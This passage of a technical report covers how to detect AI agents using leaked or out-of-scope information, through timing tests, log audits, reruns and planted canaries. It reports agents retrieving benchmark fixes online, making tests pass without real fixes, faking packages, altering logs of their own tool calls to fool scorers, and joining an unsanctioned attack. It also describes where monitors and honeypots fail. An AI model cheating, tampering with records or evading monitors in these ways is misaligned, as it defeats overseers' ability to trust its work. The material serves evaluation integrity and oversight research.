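Telling the model to ignore what it memorised does not solve the problem either. When Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to answer as if on a date before the event, the share of answers claiming knowledge of the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed (76% to 75%). *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed less than half of the performance gap between questions whose answers they could have memorised and those whose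 answers they could not. Over 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had an average squared error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, had an error of 0.204. On questions that neither model could have memorised, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

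### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, use a different method, which needs neither the right answers nor the model's probabilities. They ask for the same economic forecast twice and change only the dates:

| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| "Today" | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Interest rate, growth, inflation | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% | the same |
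| Use no other knowledge after | 15 May 2002 | the same |
| Forecast for | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |

A model that follows the instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases. The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each version, repeated this for 80 real dates, and compared the two sets with a permutation test. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower interest rates, growth and inflation with the real date, usually because they recognised the start of a recession.

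Failing this test does not prove that a model remembered the outcome. The instruction also barred models from using information from the three years before the stated date, and the explanations that Eliseev and Seleznev read mostly drew on those years. A human forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the crisis too. In a second version, the models could use everything up to the stated date. They failed again, but a forecast dated 2030 lacks the recent background that the real one has, so this version cannot separate the effect of background knowledge from that of knowledge of the future. Occasionally an explanation does reveal knowledge of the future, as when Qwen3, forecasting as of August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

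To help distinguish a leak from memorised training data, a monitor could change the dates and names in a task and run it again. The agent could still read a leaked file, but the model might no longer recall training data tied to a particular date or company. If the agent still acts too early, a leak becomes somewhat more likely, though the model may have recognised the event from other details.

### Remembered bugs

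The same confusion arises with code. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed to change. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 old Python bugs, the best model was right 76% of the time. On other popular projects, no model exceeded 53%. The models are now old, but the results for the best of them, OpenAI's o3, show how much of this success might be memory:

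| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports that don't mention a file path |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 76% | 70% |
| Newer reports from three of the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Two other popular projects | 52% | 46% |

The most useful comparison is between old and new reports from the same projects. When reports that mention a path are excluded, o3 named the right file 20 percentage points more often on the old reports. Memory of specific bugs may explain the gap, but the newer reports may also be harder, and the model may have seen some of them in training. o3 still named the right file half the time on the newer reports, so it probably succeeded largely by inference from the text.

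For a timing test, why an agent without a leak opens the right file first matters less than how often it does. If it does so 76% of the time, opening the right file first has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.76, or about 1.3, in favour of a leak. Even at 53%, the ratio is at most 1.9, so going straight to the right file is almost worthless as evidence of a leak.

By 2026 models could recall far more than file names. In the February audit that found memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers while questioning them, although another model checked that it did not reveal too much. The audit is therefore evidence of what models can recall under persistent questioning,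 but it did not measure how often they do so in an ordinary run.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less memorisation and saw no model reproduce a complete fix. But agents have retrieved fixes for SWE-bench Pro tasks from the web during a run, which a test for memorisation would not detect.

### Search results from the future

Agents that forecast past events often use a search engine restricted to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works on about 390 forecasting questions:

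| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| gave the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

Sometimes a website had updated an old page. A missile database from 2017, for instance, listed launches up to 2023. In other cases, an old article had a sidebar with new headlines, or the page showed the wrong date. Missing information could also reveal the answer. One question asked whether there would be a war between the US and Iran by 2024, and a timeline of conflict between them that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, so the answer was almost certainly no.

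These pages made forecasts look much better. On 93 questions from 2025, a model's average squared error was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The improvement can't have come from memorised training data, because all the questions came from after the model's training cutoff. The effect would be smaller on a typical question, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer.

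Lookahead propensity does not detect this kind of leak, because it measures what the model can answer without tools. It would be close to zero for these questions even if the agent had just read the answer. An evidence ledger could also miss the leak if it used the date on the page and recorded the fact as permitted. The monitor has to check when the information itself became public.

Filters help, but they don't remove every leak. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 study of a forecasting agent, a filter removed 320 of 341 leaking results, along with 577 clean ones. Only 1.5% of the results that reached the agent still leaked, but a single leak can be enough to compromise a forecast. Search rankings can also hint at later events, even when every page is clean. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan", restricted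 to articles from before the pandemic, that ranked pages about the city's virology institute prominently. A saved copy of the web from the right date avoids pages that were updated later, but rankings can still leak information unless the search engine also works without later data.

### Choosing facts the model cannot remember

The best protection against memorisation is to test agents on facts created after the model's training cutoff, such as a newly discovered bug, next month's share prices or a customer number generated for the run. The fact itself has to be new, because a fix published last week may copy a patch that someone posted online years ago.

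A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to when its knowledge ends. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that the knowledge can end months before the stated date, and for Llama-3.3-70B the difference was ten quarters. This error is fairly harmless, since the evaluator only rejects some usable facts. The problem is more serious if the developer has added newer data without changing the stated date, so the model's release date is a safer starting point. *HindsightBench* (2026) recommends measuring the cutoff on the same task as the audit, because a model's knowledge may end at different times for different tasks.

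If only old facts are available, the monitor can still give the model the task text alone, disallow "unknown" as an answer, and count how often it produces the suspicious detail without the leak. If the model gets the detail right in 30 of 100 attempts, the likelihood ratio is at most about 3.3 (1/0.30). With a base rate of 2%, the probability of a leak is no more than about 6%.

A result of zero out of 100 is less conclusive, since something the agent read during the run might have triggered a memory that the question alone did not. A similar model with an earlier training cutoff is a further check. But if that model is much weaker, it may fail because the task is too hard, which would make a leak seem more likely than it is.

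Early actions may show that the agent already had the answer. Unless that answer includes a fact the model could not have memorised, a monitor needs evidence other than timing to tell whether the answer came from training or from a leak.

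## Confirming a suspicion: log audits, reruns and planted information

A timing test estimates the probability that the agent used out-of-scope information, and an investigator can check the result in other ways. In a log audit, the investigator searches the record of the run for signs that the agent found or used the information. In a rerun, the same agent does the same task with the suspected source removed. The investigator can also plant an invented fact in a restricted place and see whether it turns up in the agent's work.

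### Searching old logs for cheating

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched its archive of evaluation logs for cases where an agent had cheated. The archive was too large for people to read, so CAISI built a tool around language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, it works as follows:

1. Three language models each read the transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, the intended solution and the run's score.
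2. Each model rates its confidence in any cheating it finds from 1 to 10 and gives the numbers of the relevant messages.
3. The tool averages the ratings and reports cases that score 5 or more.

People then checked every case in which cheating seemed to have produced a successful solution. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the results as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
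|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Made the tests pass without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Only the first two rows involve out-of-scope information. The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI found two SWE-bench Verified solutions that relied on newer code, both by OpenAI's o3, which attempted 498 tasks. That is 0.4% of o3's runs. The published 0.1% seems to be an average over five models, four of which had no such cases.

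Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one answer, and none guessed correctly. This suggests that luck is a poor explanation when an agent produces a long secret string too early.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that, in building such a tool, it helped to start with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and then remove the false positives. Clearer task rules also reduced false positives, as did giving the reviewers the intended solution. In a timing test, though, a reviewer that knows the answer may mistake a reasonable guess for foreknowledge. It would be safer for one reviewer to list the steps that look unsupported without seeing the answer, before another compares those steps with it.

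### How often the automated reviewers are wrong

CAISI did not publish error rates for its tool, but Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured them for a similar one. They had two language models scan 1,081 transcripts for "ground truth access", meaning that the agent could get information that let it pass without doing the intended task. People then graded 333 of the transcripts. The last column below applies the precision formula to a base rate of 2%:

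| Scanner | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision in the study | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% | 15% |
| Flag if either model does | 75% | 20% | 37% | 7% |
| Average of both, rounded down | 39% | 4% | 64% | 17% |

These figures imply that 13% to 16% of the transcripts in the study had the problem. Where leaks are rarer, most of the scanners' alerts would be false, so a scanner's alert is not enough to confirm an alert from a timing test. The scanner and the timing test could also both mistake an agent's good guess for a leak.

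The human grades are not fully reliable either. The reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have made them agree with it more often, and they sometimes disagreed about what counted as a violation. In one clear case, an agent was asked to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting chart, but it read the labels in the plotting program and skipped the rest. Other cases were ambiguous, such as an agent using a secret key that it apparently remembered from training. The scanners also wrongly flagged almost every transcript from one hacking benchmark, where looking for hidden information is part of the task.

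An audit that finds nothing can still be informative if it covers enough runs. If a share r of runs contain a violation and the reviewer catches a share s of those, the chance of finding none in n runs is

(1 − s·r)ⁿ.

If 5% of runs contain a violation and a scanner catches half of them, the chance that it flags none of 120 runs is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest at least 120 transcripts for a scanner, or 75 for human reviewers who catch 80%, to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same scanner would take about 600. Any particular run could still contain a violation, because the scanner misses half of them.

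Timing can also help reviewers decide which transcripts to read. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend looking at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. They also advise checking automated results by hand. Researchers from CAISI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute helped write the guide.

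### When the written reasoning is silent

In July 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published rates of attempted cheating in its own hacking evaluations. An automated monitor reviewed each run's reasoning and actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures, which correspond to 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
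|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The margin of error for each figure is about three percentage points, so the ranking of neighbouring models means little.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. Those examples were probably easier to spot than average, so the monitor may miss more than the test suggests. Any remaining false positives would inflate the reported rates.

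These rates can't be used directly as a base rate for a timing test, because they count all attempts, successful or not, and include attacks on systems outside the task as well as searches for the answer. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in its published results.

The models' written reasoning often gave no sign of the cheating. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases. Opus 4.7 decides at each step how much reasoning to write, so the 87% figure does not mean that it was hiding anything. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, because they did not always acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

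An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a leak, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of innocence. In the first calculation for the calendar run, the probability of a leak was about 29%. Suppose honest runs never contain an admission. If 40% of leaking runs also contain none, finding no admission multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.4 and lowers the probability to 14%. If 87% of leaking runs contain none, the probability falls only to 26%.

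### Reconstructing an incident from damaged records

An investigation in August 2026 tested how much auditors can learn from a very large, imperfect set of logs. The roughly 1,200 agents that had used an unsanctioned channel were supposed to be working separately on hacking tasks for OpenAI. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

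To estimate how much was missing from the records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and a small share of the communication had taken place outside that channel.

As in the refund example, gaps in a log limit how strong timing evidence can be. If the log is missing a random 10% of what agents read, an action based on a fact with no recorded source has a likelihood ratio of at most 10 in favor of improper access.

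The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times and no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. A monitor can still compare the order of steps within one transcript. Telling which of two agents knew something first is harder, because an error of a few minutes could reverse the answer.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately altered the record of some of their own tool calls. All the examples Greenblatt reports were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful changes would have been harder to find. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Whatever the motive, a monitor needs a copy of the log that the agent cannot change.

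The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and their summaries may have been too charitable. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysts had misled them.

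Results could also depend on how the investigators defined a category. A strict classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser criteria gave about 50%.

The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigators established the broad course of events and who coordinated much of it, but they could not show that any particular agent had left its records unaltered. An accusation based on timing depends on that kind of detail.

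### Running the task again without the source

Unlike an audit, a rerun that removes the record the agent was not supposed to have can show what the agent would have done without it. SafeActBench's withheld-evidence trials also removed a record, but one that agents were supposed to have.

Jain's study, published by the coding company Cursor, combined an audit with a rerun. An AI agent audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. It had the task and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed, so that a success could not influence its judgement. It classified 57% of all runs as having found the fix on the public web and 9% as having found it in the project's version history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor.

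Cursor then ran the benchmark again in a sealed environment, which hid the version history until grading and blocked the internet except for downloads from approved software registries. The company tested its own model, Composer 2.5, as well:

| Model | Normal score | Sealed score | Drop in points | Drop as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 16% |
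| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 28% |

Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study. Cursor published this result about its own model, which makes the study more credible. But the company also promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable.

For Opus 4.8 Max, we can combine the audit and the rerun to estimate how many of the retrieving successes needed the retrieval:

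successes in the normal environment: 0.871 × 731 ≈ 637

successes that retrieved the fix: 0.63 × 637 ≈ 401

successes in the sealed environment: 0.730 × 731 ≈ 534

successes lost: 637 − 534 = 103

share of retrieving successes that needed the retrieval: 103 / 401 ≈ 26%.

So only about a quarter of the successes that retrieved the fix seem to have needed it. This estimate rests on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives a sense of how far it could be wrong:

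| Assumption | If it fails | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the environment did not hurt honest runs | It cost 5% of the 236 honest successes | 23% |
| No failures turned into successes | 15 did, as in the separate repair of this benchmark | 29% |
| The auditor classified the runs correctly | Only half of the successes had retrieved the fix | 32% |

The first assumption is doubtful because agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes. CAISI saw agents install software, read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. The calculation also assumes that the sealed environment blocked every source of the fix. If the model still found the fix somewhere during the rerun, the estimate is too low.

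The GitHub-blocking test by Dan and colleagues gives a similar share, 32%, and avoids some of these problems because they followed the specific tasks on which a model had copied the solution.

Some of the remaining passes may rely on memorised fixes, so the share of solutions that the model could not have reached by reasoning alone may be well above a quarter.

The results of a rerun also depend on the model and its settings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. On a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost about 4 points at medium effort and 9 at maximum effort, while the GPT models generally lost less. Models tried to find the fix more often when the instructions told them to keep working without stopping. A rerun should therefore use the same model, effort level and instructions as the original run.

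These differences also affect the base rate. Cursor's auditor found that 63% of one model's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieval, while CAISI found that looking up newer code had produced a solution in 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. The benchmarks, models and counting methods all differ, but the gap is large enough that an investigator should not use a base rate from another setup.

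Closing one route can lead agents to take another. When Dan and colleagues switched off the network, some agents faked software packages that they could not download. Their solutions passed in the agents' environment but failed when the evaluators applied them to a clean copy of the project. Without the clean copy, the evaluators would have counted these runs as evidence that the agents did not need the network.

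### Rerunning a single suspicious run

For an individual run, the final score matters less than the early action that raised the suspicion. An agent may solve the task with or without the leak, but go straight to the right line only with it. The investigator can run the task many times with the suspected source in place and many times without it, and count how often the early action appears. If the rates are p₁ with the source and p₀ without it, the share of early actions that happen because of the source is

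(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose the calendar agent edits line 212 by step 4 in 12 of 20 runs when the official fix is in the version history, and in 1 of 20 when it is not. The share of early edits attributable to the source is (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.60, or about 92%. This is also the probability that the original early edit depended on the source, provided that the source was present in the original run and removing it changed nothing else that matters. The 5% rate without the source already includes early edits due to memorisation or sound inference.

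Twenty runs is a small sample, though. A result of 1 in 20 is still just compatible with a true rate of 25% without the source, and at that rate the share would fall to 58%.

An investigator who doesn't know the source has to remove the possible sources one at a time or all together. If the agent still acts early in the rerun, it may not have used forbidden information, or its real source may still be available. For example, the source could be a message from another agent, which would not have been in the project's files. A run that depended on a live website or on another agent that no longer exists may also be impossible to recreate.

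### Planting a fact that nobody could guess

Security engineers sometimes leave a false password or document, called a canary or honeytoken, where no legitimate task should lead, and watch for anyone using it. In the calendar project, an evaluator could put a fake "official fix" in a restricted folder that corrects the bug but includes a variable called `anchor_q7v2`. If that name appeared in the agent's patch, the agent almost certainly had access to the folder's contents and used them. There are about 1.7 million possible four-character endings made of letters and digits, so a chance match is very unlikely. Since the evaluator invented the name for this test, the model could not have memorised it or worked it out from the bug report.

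A canary for detecting leaks can be an arbitrary detail in a correct answer. This is safer than planting a wrong answer, because an agent that copies the detail does no damage. A wrong answer reveals more about whether the agent relied on the source, which is why TRACE used wrong answers to check its labels.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, study canaries for a related problem, in which an attacker tricks an agent into revealing passwords or access keys. They place fake credentials next to the real ones and check the agent's output for the fakes. A fake with the wrong length or an odd prefix would be easy to avoid, so they generate fakes from the character patterns of real credentials. They also add random noise to those patterns to limit the influence of any one real credential.

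The detector gives each output a score for how closely it resembles a leak of the canary, and it needs a threshold for raising an alert. Chauhan and Revankar set it by split conformal calibration, which in its standard form works as follows:

1. Collect n outputs from harmless runs and score them.
2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

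With 999 harmless outputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new harmless output then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, as long as it comes from the same kind of work as the others. The FCA's test of share prices similarly takes its threshold from periods that are probably innocent, and both methods fail if conditions change.

In a small set of test scenarios, the detector found every leak and raised no false alarms, with or without calibration. Calibration mainly removed the need to set the threshold by hand. When a canary appeared in an output, the chance of detecting it was 99%.

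On a larger set of attacks, the canary detector alone caught only 30%. Its false-positive rate was 0.00 on 1,000 harmless prompts. Even if that means no false alarms at all, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would then be

0.02 × 0.30 / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.003) ≈ 67%.

That figure is pessimistic but still far better than the individual log scanners' 8% to 15%. In a separate test of 50 artificial conversations, where attackers extracted secrets a little at a time, canaries caught 6% of the attacks.

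One reason for missing an attack is that the agent may reveal the real credential and leave the fakes alone. If an agent picks one credential at random from m real ones and k fakes, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance of missing a canary that the agent has revealed. With one real credential, four fakes and a β of 1%, the chance is about 79%. If something in the context shows which credential is real, it can fall to nearly zero. The detector also checks only the text that the agent writes, not the details it passes to its tools. A timing test for agents would need to check both, since much of what agents do consists of tool calls.

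### Agents that ignore the plant, and innocent agents that take it

A canary works only if the agent finds it. In a small laboratory study, *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) left a real access key exposed to an attacking agent and placed several decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent used the real key and never looked at the decoys. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one and ran new tests with another model, which used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. The instructions had told the agent where to look, so this result measures how often an agent uses a planted key after being directed to it.

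A canary hidden where no task leads is unlikely to mislead an innocent agent, but an agent with a more convenient leak may never find it. A canary placed where agents usually look catches more of them, including some that were only exploring. In one of Ghifiardi's later tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the fake one, used it and lost its access. In another test, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. Both studies used small models with at most 9.7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

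Ghifiardi calls the first case a false positive because the agent was not an attacker. But the alert correctly identified an agent using information it was not supposed to use, since the agent had its own key and chose another. An alert triggered merely by opening the file would be much weaker evidence. The PrivacyPeek results suggest that innocent agents would probably open some restricted files simply by reading too much. An investigator should therefore record separately whether an agent read the canary and whether it used it.

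Agents may also recognise planted information. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a hacking agent that correctly identified honeypots, which are fake systems, in 97% of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19% of cases otherwise. A single fake line in a real file is probably harder to spot than a honeypot, but agents that know about canaries could learn to check for them. They might then avoid the fake line and use whatever else they had found.

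Finding no trace of a canary is only weak evidence against a leak. If the canary catches 30% of leaks and almost never gives a false alarm, finding no trace of it multiplies the odds of a leak by about 0.7. A 29% probability of a leak would fall only to 22%.

### What the checks prove, cost and miss

| Check | What it can prove | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log audit | Access, and use if the agent copied something distinctive | Human review, and about $300 per transcript in the METR investigation | Anything missing from the log or altered in it |
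| Rerun without the source | Whether the agent needed the source | A sealed environment and many repeated runs | Agents that used the source without needing it |
| Canary | Access and use | Little computing, but someone has to plant it beforehand | Other sources, and agents that avoid the plant |

An audit and a rerun can produce different results for the same run and both be correct. By the estimate above, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in about 300 successful runs where it did not need to.

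Of the three checks, only the audit applies directly to a run that has already finished. A canary helps with that run only if it was already in place, but an investigator can plant one in a rerun by leaving the suspected file in place and changing an arbitrary detail of the answer inside. If the agent again acts early and its work contains the altered detail, it used the file in the rerun. It could still have got the answer some other way the first time, but that is less likely if the early action disappears when the investigator removes the file in another rerun.

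## A timing test for agent logs, with a worked example

If the access record is missing, someone investigating an agent is in much the same position as a market regulator. Both have a dated action and a fact that came out later, and both have to infer what connects them. Most parts of the market method have a counterpart in agent logs:

| Insider trading | Agent logs | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
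| Announcement | Fact revealed later | The model may have memorised an old fact |
| Account | Run | Many runs of one model share the same memory and habits |
| Trading history | Other runs of the same model | A new model version or harness may behave differently |
| Profit | Task success | No market price shows how unlikely the success was |
| Account records | Access logs | They may omit what the agent learned from its memory or from other agents |

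A trader who buys at 7 cents and wins was right about something that most of the market doubted. Agent logs have no such price to show how unlikely a success was. An agent may solve a task simply because it was easy, so the monitor has to measure how often the same agent succeeds without the leak.

That measurement is at least possible with agents, because an investigator can run nearly identical copies on the same task as often as the budget allows. But Ren and colleagues note that agents do not reliably repeat their decisions on identical inputs, and that vendors update hosted models, so a firm may be running a different version from the one it validated. A single rerun therefore proves little, and the monitor needs a record of which version made the original run.

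In other ways, agents are harder to test than traders. They have memorised facts about thousands of companies and code projects and, as Lin and colleagues found, they often act before they have the evidence. The test therefore has to look for early actions that contain a specific detail the agent should not have known yet.

### The nearest published trials

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a calendar-time test for leaks on agent logs, so the procedure below is a proposal. It combines parts that researchers have tested separately.

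The closest study, Ye's *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026), concerns memorised facts. Agents had to predict which of two companies would have higher revenue growth, using only filings from before a cutoff date. Ye first asked each model, without tools, for the companies' later revenues, to find out which company's revenues it remembered better. Ye predicted that the agent would investigate that company more when it saw the real company names than when they were masked, and fixed the predicted direction for every task before running any agents.

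Neither model behaved as predicted. Qwen showed no clear effect, and DeepSeek spent a smaller share of its search on the company it remembered better. Perhaps a model searches less when it can already recall the information, but Ye could not confirm this. A monitor that checked only for extra searches about the better-remembered company would have found nothing.

Ye then planted a leak by putting one company's true future revenue in the prompt. The agent's final choice moved towards that company on 17 tasks, moved away from it on 4 and did not move on 27. If the direction of these changes were random, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The agent's search pattern hardly changed. This suggests that a timing test should focus on the agent's final action, such as an order or an edit, and give less weight to what it looks at along the way.

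*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) is closer in method because it applies a permutation test to logs from a real incident. It shuffles the agents' identities among the positions in a revision history to check whether some pairs worked together more than chance would explain. However, it looks for collusion and does not use facts with a reveal time.

### The procedure

1. Choose the facts to test, and the rule for dating them, before looking at any actions.
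2. Set the availability time for each fact in each run.
3. Find the actions that fit a fact before its availability time.
4. Check how often the same actions also fit facts borrowed from unrelated runs, and give the rarest matches the highest scores.
5. Score a set of clean runs, in which the agent had no access to the suspected source.
6. Set a threshold that only a small share of clean runs exceed.
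7. Confirm each alert with evidence that does not depend on timing.

In the calendar-library example, the monitor could decide before 12 March to test a single fact, the line and text of the maintainers' change, and to date it by its first public appearance anywhere. Others should be able to verify that the monitor did not revise this choice later. For example, *Track or Follow?* (2026), a study of a trading system, recorded a hash of its questions, prompts, model versions and analysis code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The study's code blocked every calculation that depended on the outcomes until the hash was recorded.

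For facts that an agent could have found on the web, the availability time should come from saved, time-stamped copies of the pages, as El Lahib and colleagues recommend.

The test also has to examine the moments when the agent decides. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a check that replays a trading run with random prices and headlines after a chosen cutoff day. If anything the agent observed before that day changes, information has leaked backwards. The researchers planted four kinds of leak to test the check. With its original settings, it caught only the headlines dated three days early, so a clean result could have been misleading. The agents decided every fifth trading day, but the check placed its cutoffs as if they decided daily, so a leak reaching back only a few hours or a day could fall between a decision and the cutoff.

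### Facts borrowed from other runs

Some actions fit almost any fact. If most bugs in a project lead to changes in the same file, an early edit to that file will often turn out to be "correct". To measure this, the monitor compares the edit with the fixes for other bugs in the project, which had nothing to do with the run. This is a permutation test in which the facts change places and the actions stay where they were. One possible score is

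score = log₂((m + 1) / (k + 1)),

where m is the number of borrowed facts and k is the number that the action also fits. An action scores zero if it does not fit the real fact or comes after the availability time.

Suppose the monitor compares the calendar run with 400 other fixes. Sixty change `offsets.py`, so editing the right file scores log₂(401/61), or about 2.7. None of the 400 changes line 212, so editing the right line scores log₂(401), or about 8.6.

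Shuffling the times of an agent's actions would be a worse comparison. Agents usually search first and edit later, and shuffling would create runs with the opposite order. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated agents that explore less as they learn. Shuffling removes that trend, so the shuffled data no longer resemble innocent behaviour.

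Comparing the agent's actions with fixes borrowed from the other 400 bugs controls only for coincidental matches. Even an honest agent will match the fix for its own bug far more often than a borrowed one, because the bug report describes that bug. A high score could still be due to inference or memory, and the monitor needs clean runs to estimate their effects.

### The clean runs

More logs of the same kind would not solve this problem. Zhang and Stadie similarly proved that in forecasting tests, a researcher cannot use scores alone to distinguish memorised outcomes from skill and legitimate background knowledge, however many forecasts they collect. The researcher needs an outside reference, such as a similar model that could not have known the outcomes. For agents, the best reference is the same model in the same harness, doing the same kind of task without access to the suspected source.

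Runs that an evaluator calls clean may still contain leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit in which 137 of 10,000 search results stated a later fact despite having passed a filter for later information. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak, assuming the leaks are spread evenly. Most leaks would probably concern some other fact, but those about the tested fact will make early correct actions look normal, so the monitor will set the threshold too high and miss real cases.

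### Correcting for repeated tests

A coding run can contain hundreds of actions, and testing each one separately soon produces a false alert. If a run contains 200 independent tests and each has a 1% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

So a test that seems to be wrong only 1% of the time would flag about 87% of innocent runs. That share is lower if the tests overlap, because their false alerts tend to fall in the same runs.

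The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. A limit of 2% of innocent runs flagged would allow each of the 200 tests a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, and a rate that low is hard to measure.

Calibrating on whole runs is better. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) did this for a monitor that predicts whether an agent will fail. It took the highest score from each successful run and set the threshold from those maxima. This accounts for long runs having more chances to reach a high score by accident. A leak test would use clean runs in place of the successful ones.

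The monitor needs enough clean runs for the threshold to be reliable. If α is the acceptable false-positive rate and δ is the acceptable risk that the true rate is higher, the minimum number is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

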